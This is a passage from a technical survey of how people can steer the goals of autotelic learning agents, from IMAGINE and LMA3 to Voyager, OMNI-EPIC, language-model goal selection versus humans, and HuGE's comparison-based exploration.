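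That memory is important because the agent comes across some goals far more often than others. Over 800,000 random steps, an agent encountered an open, empty freezer 4,975 times, water 473 times and water in a running sink 68 times. It never came across any of the harder goals. If the agent trains on its stored experience in proportion to how much there is, it trains much more on the freezer than on the water. Teodorescu and colleagues' agent therefore chooses a goal first and then looks for an episode to replay, so a goal it has achieved once gets as much training as one it has achieved thousands of times. Without this rule, the score fell from 71.9 to 50.3. A person's remark about a rare event may be their most valuable, but it needs a similar rule to have much effect.

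The nonsense goals, such as obtaining substances with invented names, made up 100 of the 114 goals the agent received, yet its score was not significantly lower. Pursuing an impossible goal still produced varied behaviour, and the partner could describe anything useful that happened along the way. In Playground, extra nonsense had removed the gain from imagination, but that gain was on goals the partner never described. Nonsense may matter more when the agent has to work out what a goal means for itself.

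The final row comes from an agent that preferred goals it achieved about half the time, tried random actions after each attempt, and sometimes went straight on to another goal. Scores on the hard goals varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 36 to 48 points wherever the average was above zero, so only the larger differences in that column mean much. An agent that happened to find water early had an advantage for the rest of training.

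### Skills first, words afterwards

DECSTR, the three-block agent, learns language at a different time. Akakzia and colleagues wanted to model the fact that infants pursue goals before they can talk, so they divided the agent's development into three phases:

- **Skill learning.** The agent practises its 35 arrangements without hearing a word.
- **Language learning.** The trained agent goes on pursuing its own goals while a program describes one change in each episode, such as "get red above green". There are 102 possible sentences. Each of 5,000 examples consists of the arrangement before, the sentence and the arrangement after.
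- **Following instructions.** The agent receives one of the sentences and carries it out.

The 5,000 examples train a generator, a neural network that takes the current arrangement and a sentence and proposes a target arrangement. It can propose many different targets for the same sentence. For example, two blocks side by side can satisfy "Put red close to green", and so can a pyramid or a pile with blue at the bottom, green in the middle and red on top.

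On average, 16.7 arrangements fit a given sentence and starting point, and the training examples included only a fifth of them. In 100 draws, the generator produced at least 90% of the fitting arrangements, and at least 93% of its outputs were correct. Both figures held even for sentences that Akakzia and colleagues had left out of its training.

The agent carried out 89% of single instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five, because it had several targets and could draw a different one after a failure. It could also combine instructions. For "and" it takes the targets that two sentences share, for "or" it pools them, and for "not" it takes the known arrangements that are not targets of the sentence. With these combinations, it succeeded 74% of the time at the first attempt and 94% within five.

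Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that, like IMAGINE, learned directly from sentences, but had a perfect success test and no imagined goals. This agent always succeeded at moving blocks together and apart but never managed to stack them, and its success rate was 76% however many attempts it had. The comparison may be unfair because the paper reports only 14,000 training episodes for this agent, about 1% of what DECSTR needed to master its skills, though that figure may be a misprint.

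Representing goals as yes-or-no facts made DECSTR slower to train but much easier to instruct in words. DECSTR needed 1.24 million episodes to reach 95% success, while an agent whose goals were exact block coordinates needed 708,000. But when Akakzia and colleagues trained a generator to turn sentences into coordinates, it produced no correct targets for sentences it hadn't seen.

In DECSTR, though, language comes too late to steer learning. As Sigaud and colleagues note, it plays no role while the agent acquires its skills. The agent has already chosen what to practise before it receives its first sentence, and the 5,000 descriptions change only the generator. An instruction therefore selects from what the agent can already do, without extending its abilities or redirecting its practice.

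With three blocks, the lack of human teaching during skill learning matters little, because the agent masters every arrangement anyway. With five, an agent working alone never discovers the tall stacks, so no sentence could get it to build them. Akakzia and colleagues left teaching during skill learning to future work. GANGSTR later added a partner who teaches during this phase, though without words.

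### Steering by choosing what to describe

Sigaud and colleagues point out that a partner who describes some interactions and not others is guiding which goals the agent learns to represent. The partner gives no orders and may not think of this as teaching. The IMAGINE experiments don't measure how strong this influence is, because the partner left out the same 64 achievable goals in every run, leaving no other selection to compare. ScienceWorld comes closer to measuring it, since the choice of 14 phrases out of some 50,000 decided whether the agent learned anything about water.

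*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly by describing the same behaviour in two ways. The agent picked up objects in a simulated house about 10,000 times. Flamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures, then labelled the last image of each episode. When Flamingo was asked what the object was, its labels taught the agent to fetch things by name, and when it was asked about the object's colour, its labels for the same episodes taught the agent to fetch things by colour.

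In an experiment with ten unfamiliar objects, the agent's success at lifting the named object rose from 7.1%, no better than chance, to 64.4% after it learned by imitating its own episodes, relabelled by Flamingo. Perfect labels would have raised success to 97.9%, but only 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the expected word. A person only had to supply a short question, and with a few examples the researchers could also have the agent learn which objects an imaginary user liked. The experiment shows that descriptions can determine what an agent learns from its behaviour, but not whether they change what it would choose to practise, because this agent didn't choose its own goals.

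More recent work uses descriptions to help agents learn tasks that a person has already set. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train robots on instructions that the robots almost always fail at first. If a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts in a roll of tape instead, a vision-language model uses the video to generate the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", which the robot did carry out. The model can also output that the robot did nothing meaningful. A separate check then judges which attempts fit the new instruction, and it can return "unsure". Removing any of these safeguards reduced the benefit.

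With descriptions, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same learning algorithm without them. In simulation, a robot commanded to close a microwave could never do it at first. With descriptions, it learned to succeed 60% of the time, partly by practising what it had done by accident, such as pulling the door open. Without them, its success rate stayed at 0%.

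IMAGINE has no such command to keep it to a direction, and it recombines a person's descriptions into goals that the person never mentioned. Suppose someone has described grasping red objects of all 32 types and then adds the sentence "grow red lion". By the rule above, the agent can now imagine growing the other 31, though the person may have wanted none of those goals. Nineteen of them are achievable because they involve animals and plants, but the other twelve involve furniture, food and water, which can't grow.

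These goals also take up a large part of the agent's time. IMAGINE draws half of its goals from the sentences it has heard and half from those it has imagined. With 192 in one group and 136 in the other, and uniform draws within each, an imagined goal comes up 1.4 times as often as one the partner actually described. Attempts to grow furniture alone account for

$$0.5 \times \frac{44}{136} \approx 16\%$$

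of all practice.

The partner never corrects the agent about an imagined goal, because its silence counts as failure only for sentences it has used before. The agent relies instead on its own success test, which is less accurate for new sentences. In a separate trial, the test's F1 score was 0.98 for familiar sentences and 0.64 for new ones, where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

Colas and colleagues suggested two ways to filter out the useless goals. An agent could train several success tests and drop any goal on which they disagree, or it could favour goals on which it is making progress. *MAGELLAN* later took the second approach, in a text world built on Playground. A pretrained language model could also propose more sensible goals in the first place. But a filter based on progress removes only goals the agent can't learn. If a person describes watering the roses and the agent then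 imagines watering the weeds, the filter will keep the new goal because the agent can make progress on it.

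## Adding goals to agents that use a language model to invent them

IMAGINE could only recombine phrases its partner had already used, so it tried to grow lamps and could never have generated the goal of tidying a room. A language model trained on a large body of human writing can suggest tidying the room and will usually rule out growing the lamp. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to invent goals for autotelic agents, and often to judge whether the agents have reached them. People then need to supply fewer goals. They also have new ways to add one, because they can edit the text that the model's suggestions depend on.

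### How the loop works

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, an agent that learns in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen. The kitchen holds seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients, and an episode lasts 25 steps. ChatGPT proposes goals, describes what the agent has done and judges whether it has succeeded.

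1. ChatGPT receives a transcript of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached before. It proposes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list. For example, it splits serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair into frying the potato, roasting the apple and putting both on the chair.
2. The agent replays the actions it has stored for each part. It then tries random actions, favouring those it has rarely used.
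3. ChatGPT reads the new transcript and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them.
4. In a separate call, ChatGPT checks the main goal, its parts and the descriptions from step 3.
5. For each goal achieved, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that has worked so far.

Step 3 is hindsight relabelling in words, which a simulated partner did in IMAGINE. Step 4 replaces a hand-written success test. When people checked 100 transcripts, they found that ChatGPT missed 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures. Replaying stored actions works only because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, so LMA3 provides little evidence of how well an agent could learn such goals in a changing world.

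A person can enter a loop like this in five ways:

- writing a few seed tasks from which the model develops others
- putting advice or examples in the model's prompt
- typing a goal while the agent is running
- editing the notes that the agent keeps between sessions
- taking over from the model as proposer or judge

An example that a person puts in the prompt reaches the model at every call, while a goal they type may reach it only once.

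### Advice in the prompt

The human advice in LMA3 goes only to the relabeller in step 3, not to the goal generator in step 1. The relabeller's prompt always contains two sample transcripts, each with a list of goals achieved. Adding advice replaces goals such as slicing a bell pepper with more elaborate ones, such as opening three containers or finding out whether there is anything on the key holder. Colas and colleagues report 11 examples, although the printed prompt with advice has ten. They also rewrote the accompanying sample reasoning, so the comparison tests both changes together.

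They measured the effect on later goals by looking at the verb that begins each goal. If $p_s$ is the fraction of goals that begin with verb $s$, the effective number of verbs is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s\right).$$

$D$ is 20 when the goals are spread evenly over 20 verbs and close to 1 when nearly all of them begin with "cook".

Over five runs of each version, advice produced a lasting increase in the diversity of goals. Goals that combined several actions became more common, and goals that used general words such as "ingredient" became slightly more common. Switching on the goal generator after 4,000 episodes gave only a slight boost by comparison.

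That is a large effect for about ten examples, but the examples were used in all 10,000 episodes of a run. Part of the effect is also on wording. The advice is to give richer descriptions, so the relabeller would produce a more varied list even if the agent behaved exactly as before. The agent then practises the goals on that list, which probably changes its behaviour too, but the diversity measures don't separate the two effects.

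Agents scored 98% with advice and 99% without it on 69 ordinary goals that the experimenters had written, such as slicing a yellow potato. For this test, a perfect relabeller searched each agent's stored actions for any that achieved the goals, so the scores mean that both versions had achieved almost all of them at some point. The agent therefore seems to have moved towards more complicated goals because of the advice while still achieving the simple ones, but there is little evidence that the advice extended what it could do.

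### Taking over as proposer or judge

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out and judges the result. If the program still fails after four rounds of revision, GPT-4 proposes another task. The agent saves programs that work in a skill library and retrieves the five most relevant for each new task. The prompt for proposing tasks lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. It also always includes the instruction to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

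When Wang and colleagues replaced the tasks GPT-4 proposed with a random curriculum, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. A curriculum that people designed also did worse than GPT-4's, partly because it didn't account for the agent's current situation. A person who takes over proposing tasks should therefore watch the game, not just write a list beforehand.

Wang and colleagues also had people take over planning or checking while Voyager built a house and a Nether Portal, a doorway to another part of the game. In one arrangement, the person divided the construction into small steps and gave them to the agent in order. In the other, the person looked at the unfinished structure and described what was wrong with it. GPT-4 could not do this because the available version accepted only text.

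This is good evidence that a person can fill either role, but it doesn't show how much help the agent needed. The main text doesn't report how many inputs people gave or include any measurement of what Voyager chose to do afterwards. Programs written for a person's tasks could influence later behaviour through the skill library. The library clearly helps with assigned tasks. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks by itself but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. However, this result only concerns how well an agent carries out a task. A person who wanted Voyager to keep building houses would need to influence which tasks GPT-4 proposes.

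Voyager might not have proposed a house without help. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a successor that can use images, the original prompt focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond, because the model couldn't process images. The exploration that Wang and colleagues call self-driven therefore already followed a direction its designers had chosen.

### Seed tasks and the model's idea of what is interesting

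In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents the training world as well as the goal. A person starts the task archive with a few descriptions in ordinary language. The system then picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failures, and asks the model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.

Another call to the model turns the description into a program. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the program builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the episode if the robot falls off. The model then compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise a simulated robot trains on it, and the task enters the archive as a success if the robot learns it, or as a failure if repeated attempts don't work.

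The seeds have the most direct influence at the beginning, when they are the only examples. With $s$ seeds in an archive of $N$ tasks, the chance of picking a seed as the starting point is $s/N$, so with three seeds and 100 tasks it is 3%. An added goal is diluted in the same way under uniform sampling, but here the other 97 tasks all descend from the seeds. If the seeds are all about obstacle courses, much of the archive may be too.

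It is unclear how strong that inheritance is. The description of the method mentions "a few" seeds and includes no comparison between different sets. Researchers could test this by starting the system several times from obstacle courses and several times from ball games, then comparing the archives after a few hundred tasks.

Seeds and invented tasks take the same form, so a person could presumably add another description later. But a model that filters tasks by interest could then work against that person. *OMNI* (2023), the forerunner of OMNI-EPIC, describes a sampler that first weights tasks by learning progress and then multiplies the weight of any task the model finds boring by 0.001. Suppose a person's goal has the same learning progress as nine others, and the model finds only the person's goal boring. Its share of practice falls from 10% to

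$$\frac{0.001}{9 + 0.001} \approx 0.011\%,$$

or about one episode in 9,000. The person can respond by changing the examples of interesting tasks in the model's prompt, which might do more for the goal than proposing it again.

### Standing instructions in newer systems

Two systems from 2026 also rely on detailed instructions that their designers wrote. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes a model that watches video of simulated battles and chooses the next map and difficulty from a fixed list. Its prompt suggests a harder level or a different map when the agents win more than about 70% of the time, and an easier level or a different map when they win less than about 30%. It also forbids repeating a combination of map and difficulty. A person could change the whole curriculum by editing the prompt, without changing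 the learning algorithm.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model designs practice tasks for Craftax, the survival game that Pappalardo and colleagues used. The model is instructed to design short tasks that focus on one difficulty and start the agent with suitable tools. The agent earns rewards for every achievement in the game, and reaching the goal the model selects ends the episode. Adding a goal to such a system would change how long the agent practises in a given situation, but reaching it would earn no special reward.

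Pappalardo and colleagues built a system in which the experimenter names the target and a language model picks the helpful goals. It suits a person who knows what they want but not how the agent should get there.

### Typed goals and stored notes

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes what happened to goals and remarks that a user typed between an agent's runs. The agent was built around Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and could list, read and write files. In each run, it received any message from the user, wrote itself a task, carried it out and saved notes of its choosing. Its memory kept only these notes between runs. The paper reports what the agent did but not how often, so the findings are only suggestive.

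The agent reliably carried out tasks that the user described step by step. It could also follow an instruction to find a task in one file and write the answer in another, so a person can leave a goal for it in a file. When tasks were vague, it often gave up early or failed to look for the information it needed.

When the user gave no task, the agent's choices depended heavily on the system prompt. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often kept reading the same ones. Over several unsupervised runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. The paper attributes this to the model's training data, in which such exercises are common.

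The agent's stored notes were its only record of earlier runs. If it did not record a finished task, or recorded the result but not the task, it tended to propose the same task again. Its choices were most varied when the experimenters encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together.

When the user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choices sensibly in the next run, but it didn't save the request, so the feedback soon stopped influencing it. A simple fix could be for the software to copy every user remark into the notes file automatically, though the experiment didn't include this.

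*Is this machine playing?* provides stronger evidence about notes. Its agent, Eko, used the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks to stack and hills to climb. The software reset each copy's session every hour, keeping only the agent's files. Each new session began with the full main notes file in the prompt.

The experimenters later deleted particular notes and gave the agents set tasks. One agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without its notes on this, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent had wrongly concluded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them. It built taller towers after the experimenters removed that belief.

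These tests show that notes affect what an agent can do, but not whether they affect which goals it chooses, because the experimenters assigned the tasks. One agent's history suggests that notes can affect its goals. It recorded that climbing was not worth the time, never climbed a platform, and spent most of its run making pictures out of blocks. At the start of each session, it reviewed its earlier pictures and picked a new subject. A person might get the agent to build an arch by adding a line about it to the notes file, but nobody intervened during these runs.

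Describing a personality in the prompt affected the agents' range of activities less than changing the language model did. The usual set-up included a file describing Eko as curious and easily bored. Five agents without the file, and with a shorter system prompt, took up about the same range of activities as those with the usual set-up. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer kinds of activities, even though they had the file.

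### Whether language models choose goals as people do

LMA3 used ChatGPT as a rough substitute for human interests because the agent needed far more responses than people could supply in real time. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested how good such a substitute is by comparing five language models with 175 people who had played an alchemy game in an earlier study.

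The game offers six potions. In each round the player picks one as a goal, chooses two or four ingredients in order and learns whether the recipe worked. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, and a four-ingredient potion has 24. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so finding one can help the player find another.

After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players chose freely for 144 rounds. They then took a test on all six potions and two new ones. Nobody had told them about the test or offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn was largely their own idea.

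The models played a text version, with the results of earlier rounds in the prompt. Each model played 50 games, and the next table gives averages. The second column shows the result of applying the formula for $D$ to the six potions, using each group's average entropy. Choosing all six equally often would give 6. The last column covers only the six original potions.

| Player | Effective number of goals | Same goal as last time | Two-ingredient goals | Success in free rounds | Success on test |
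|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | 54% | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 53% | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 4.1 | 35% | 63% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2 | 94% | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 93% | 62% | 7% | 16% |

People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then practice them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and kept making it, so they succeeded often in the free rounds but did poorly on the test. An agent that sampled goals by learning progress would have moved on once it knew the recipe.

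In all 50 games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually kept choosing that potion without ever finding the recipe. Its 62% for two-ingredient goals therefore mostly reflects which potion was listed first. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched goals more often than people did and learned little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, repeated goals about as often as people did and learned almost every recipe, though its choices were less varied than theirs. On all the measures combined, every model, including Gemini, differed more from the person most like it than people differed from one another.

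Molinaro and colleagues checked several other explanations. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words changed little, except that Claude's results improved with the acrobatic moves. When models were asked to reason step by step, Qwen3's choices became more varied, raising its effective number of goals to about 2.1, but GPT-5 chose the same goal 98% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser and repeated its goal 84% of the time. In a separate fishing game that measured how long players stick with a goal, Gemini again behaved much like people, while most of the others did not.

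The developers of these models have since released newer ones, which may choose differently. Gemini's results were far from GPT-5's in the same task, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

### What this means for steering by prompt

Molinaro and colleagues also asked three of the models to act like a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 still repeated its goal 95% of the time and Qwen3 94%. Gemini changed more, but it became less like people in some ways. It repeated goals only 33% of the time and went through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

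The instruction and the Eko experiment's personality file both described who the model should be, but not which goals to choose. LMA3's advice, which did have a clear effect, consisted of example goals. Showing the model examples of the desired goals is therefore probably a better way to influence an agent's goals than describing a curious or typical human. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different models and tasks. To test it, the same agent could be given a persona, a few example goals and a direct instruction such as "learn every recipe", each in a separate run.

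A direct instruction might also prevent much of the repetition. Voyager's prompt includes a request for diversity, and the battle curriculum has a rule against repeats, but in the alchemy prompt the model is only asked which potion it would like to make. The results show what these models choose when nobody tells them to explore, and they may propose different goals in a well-designed loop.

### Using a model in place of a human proposer

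Whether a model can adequately replace a person depends on the purpose. A proposer meant to train a capable agent doesn't have to choose goals as people do. GANGSTR's partner was a program with a map, and it was useful because it proposed goals just beyond the agent's reach. Gemini's unusually regular practice might be an advantage in that role, although choosing goals for oneself isn't the same as choosing them for a learner with different abilities.

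The differences matter much more if the aim is to find out how an agent would develop among people. Fifty proposals from a model that nearly always repeats itself might contain only one or two distinct goals, while fifty from a group of people would probably contain many more. Researchers who used such a model as the agent's social partner could wrongly conclude that human proposals add little variety to what an agent learns.

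## Ranking outcomes so that exploration leans one way

Comparing two outcomes an agent has already reached takes much less knowledge than proposing what it should try next. Someone who couldn't say how a robot arm should push a puck around two walls can still tell which of two pictures shows the puck closer to its target. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method built on such comparisons. The agent chooses each intermediate goal itself from the states it has already visited, and the person's answers make some choices more likely than others.

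### From answers to intermediate goals

HuGE needs a final target, such as a position in the far room of a simulated building. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent draws a state it has visited before, called a breadcrumb, favouring those that seem close to the target.
2. It tries to return to the breadcrumb, and stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
3. From there it moves at random for a while and may reach somewhere new.
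4. It relabels the episode in hindsight and trains its policy.
5. Every so often, a person looks at pairs of visited states and clicks on the one closer to the target, or on "I don't know". A neural network called the goal selector learns from the answers.

If nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues without them.

The goal selector gives each state $s$ a score $f(s,g)$, an estimate of its distance from the target $g$, so a lower score is better. It predicts that a person will pick $s_1$ over $s_2$ with probability

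$$P = \frac{e^{-f(s_1,g)}}{e^{-f(s_1,g)} + e^{-f(s_2,g)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. If the scores are 1 and 2, the model expects people to pick the first state 73% of the time. With $y = 1$ when the person picks $s_1$ and $y = 0$ when they pick $s_2$, the loss for one answer is

$$L = -\,y\log P - (1-y)\log(1-P).$$

Reducing this loss lowers the score of the chosen state relative to the other. The agent then draws its breadcrumb $b$ from the set $D$ of visited states with probability

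$$p(b \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(b,g)}}{\sum_{s \in D} e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the agent trusts the goal selector.

Torne and colleagues print the selection rule with a minus sign but the loss without one. Read literally, with "greater" meaning "better", their loss gives better states higher scores, and the selection rule then sends the agent away from the target. The mismatch is probably a misprint, since the experiments could hardly have worked with it. The formulas above use a minus sign in both places, as do Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. Torné Villasevil's (2023) master's thesis on an earlier version, also titled *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, prints both formulas without the minus sign. That works if $f$ measures closeness, although the text of the thesis calls it a distance.

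Suppose an agent has visited three places, and the goal selector has scored them as follows.

| Visited state | Score | Share at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Share at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway to the target room | 1 | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Corridor | 2 | 33.2% | 11.7% |
| Starting room | 3 | 30.1% | 1.6% |

At low trust the agent explores almost as it would if nobody had answered, while at high trust it usually starts from the doorway. But if wrong answers swapped the scores of the doorway and the starting room, the high-trust agent would return to the doorway only about once in 60 episodes.

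Low trust also causes the same dilution as uniform sampling. If the agent has stored 1,000 states in the starting room and only ten at the doorway, the doorway gets 1.2% of the draws at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 35% at $\alpha = 2$.

### Why wrong answers don't redefine success

HuGE uses human answers only to decide where to explore. The policy learns by a separate method, which Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, introduced as goal-conditioned supervised learning. It treats every episode as a demonstration of how to reach the states along the way. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in state $s_{t+h}$ some $h$ steps later, then $a_t$ was a reasonable action for getting from one to the other. The policy learns to imitate it by maximising

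$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, g = s_{t+h}).$$

A 50-step episode supplies 1,225 such examples, and none of them contains a human answer.

The answers still affect the policy indirectly, because they influence which episodes the agent can imitate. If people send a robot to the wrong room, it correctly learns this as a way to reach that room, not the target. Success still means finishing near the target, regardless of the answers.

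Wrong answers have more influence in the usual way of learning from comparisons, which turns people's preferences into a reward and trains the agent to maximize it. A wrong answer can create a false peak in the reward, and an agent that reaches that peak has no incentive to leave.

Torne and colleagues tested this with a program that answered in place of a person in Four Rooms, a small navigation task. They added random errors to the distances the program compared. The largest errors had a scale of 1, while the whole journey was about 1.6 long. The resulting scores had three peaks, one of which was the target. The agent explored around all three and took longer, but it still learned to reach the target.

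Torné Villasevil went further and deliberately gave the goal selector answers that pointed to the room before the target room. The agent still learned to reach the target. This was a fairly gentle test, because an agent moving at random in that room has a good chance of entering the target room. Answers that led the agent to the opposite end of a large maze could delay it far longer.

### What the convergence claim assumes

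According to Torne and colleagues, bad or missing answers hamper exploration, but the policy still converges to the optimal one. They base this claim on earlier results about the learning method, not on a proof of their own.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a guarantee for environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result, provided the agent that collects the data has some chance of taking any action in any state. If the learned policy differs from the ideal imitator by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, its chance of being at the goal when the episode ends is within $\varepsilon T$ of the best possible, where $T$ is the length of the episode. With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall can be as large as 50 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't require the policy to take the shortest route.

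Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) extend the theory in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They prove that this family of methods finds optimal policies in fully predictable environments and, under certain conditions, nearly optimal ones in almost predictable environments. They also give an example of a less predictable environment in which a tiny change causes a sudden jump in performance. Their analysis covers finite environments and doesn't account for neural network errors or limited data.

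A real robot that learns from camera images meets none of these conditions exactly. The theory also sets no useful limit on how long learning takes. Even if random movements have some chance of building a tower, they could need a billion episodes to do it, which would be impractical.

### Six simulated tasks

Torne and colleagues tried HuGE on two navigation tasks and four manipulation tasks. The hardest tasks required the robot to open three things in a kitchen in order, stack three blocks, or assemble a small castle from four pieces. A program supplied the answers by using a hand-written reward function to compare states.

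The table gives the distance from the target at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. "Relabelling alone" is the method of Ghosh and colleagues without guided exploration. The last two columns show results for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on a reward learned from comparisons and on the hand-written reward that produced HuGE's answers, respectively.

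| Task | HuGE | Relabelling alone | Reward learned from comparisons | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE also eventually performed as well as an agent that always explored from the best state it had visited. This is strong evidence that rough comparisons are enough to guide exploration, but weaker evidence that the separation itself is responsible, because the agents in the last two columns also used a different learning algorithm.

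Five of the six tasks lack an important comparison with an agent that returns to rarely visited states and explores from there without guidance. Torne and colleagues tested such an agent only in Four Rooms, where it finished at an average distance of 0.13, much better than relabelling alone. In that task, the answers mostly redirected exploration that would have covered the building anyway. The answers may well have extended what the agent could reach in the castle task, but nobody ran the unguided version there to check.

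### Answers from people

In the largest human trial, 109 people gave 2,678 answers about the kitchen task. They were unpaid volunteers living in 13 countries, recruited through acquaintances, and nearly three quarters had a degree. They could answer whenever they liked. Giving 30 answers took less than two minutes, so the full set took about three hours of human time.

The agent learned the task and did better than with either the program's answers or 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues reasonably conclude that a wider variety of people does no harm. The trial doesn't show that variety helped, since the larger group also gave 60% more answers. According to Torné Villasevil, the agent in the kitchen trial had started from five demonstrations. In Four Rooms, an agent learned from scratch with 660 answers from two people, but the same number was not enough for an agent that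 turned the answers into a reward.

One person gave about 130 answers while a real robot arm learned to pick up and place socks, and 150 while it learned to draw the letter U. Learning to draw took six hours. For the sock task, the paper gives 20 hours in one passage and about 30 in another, and the thesis also gives 30. With either figure, the person answered fewer than seven questions an hour on the sock task.

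These counts leave out much of the human help. Both tasks began with five demonstrations, which trained the policy and also gave the goal selector pairs of states to learn from, since the later state in a demonstration is presumably closer to the target. If each drawing demonstration lasted the full 12 steps, the five supplied 390 comparisons (78 each), more than twice as many as the person's answers.

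### Fewer answers or shorter training

A goal selector makes each answer more useful, because what it learns from one pair affects the scores of similar states. Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with Dynamical Distance Learning, an earlier method in which a person picks a state and the agent explores from exactly that one. In Four Rooms, HuGE needed 40% fewer answers with queries every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer with queries every 500. The older method also became unreliable when queries were rare, failing in two of four runs with queries every 100 episodes and in three of four with queries every 500.

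Asking less often reduced the total number of answers HuGE needed but lengthened training. In simulation, extra episodes take very few resources, so it makes sense to save the person's time. On a real robot, operating hours are usually scarcer, so frequent questions are the better choice. Collecting five answers at a time worked about as well as collecting 20 or 100, though a single answer was clearly too few.

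### Training without resets

HuGE's agent must begin every episode from the same place, so in the sock experiment a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners. GEAR, a follow-up system by Balsells and colleagues, removes this requirement by having the robot alternate between going to the target and returning to the start.

Without resets, a state that looks close to the target may be impossible to reach from the robot's current state. GEAR therefore estimates how often the robot's past experience contains a trip from the current state to each candidate. It discards the candidates that fall below a threshold and applies the human scores to the rest. If nothing passes, the robot moves at random. In simulation, HuGE without resets often chose unreachable states and got trapped, while GEAR reached far more of its intermediate goals and learned all four test tasks. The threshold needs careful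 tuning, though, because only one of the four values that Balsells and colleagues tried in a navigation task worked well.

The researchers also used paid crowd workers, who earned $0.50 for answering 12 questions. In simulated trials, four of the 12 questions had known answers, and the researchers excluded workers who did badly on them. GEAR learned about as well from these workers as from experts in computer science and robotics.

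Two real robots then learned from crowd workers. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push an object between two corners with 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. Each started with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to nudge the arm's object out of a corner roughly every 30 minutes. Balsells and colleagues point out that a comparison takes little effort but provides only one bit of information.

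### Rankings from a model

Later methods use comparisons more directly in training. In *MENTOR* (2024), people compare subgoals, and their answers train a reward model that guides a high-level policy for choosing subgoals. A separate constraint keeps the subgoals within the agent's current ability.

Vision-language models can also make these comparisons. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which asks the model to describe two images and then decide which comes closer to the goal. Like HuGE's volunteers, the model can decline to choose. The paper's own method instead has the model rate one image at a time.

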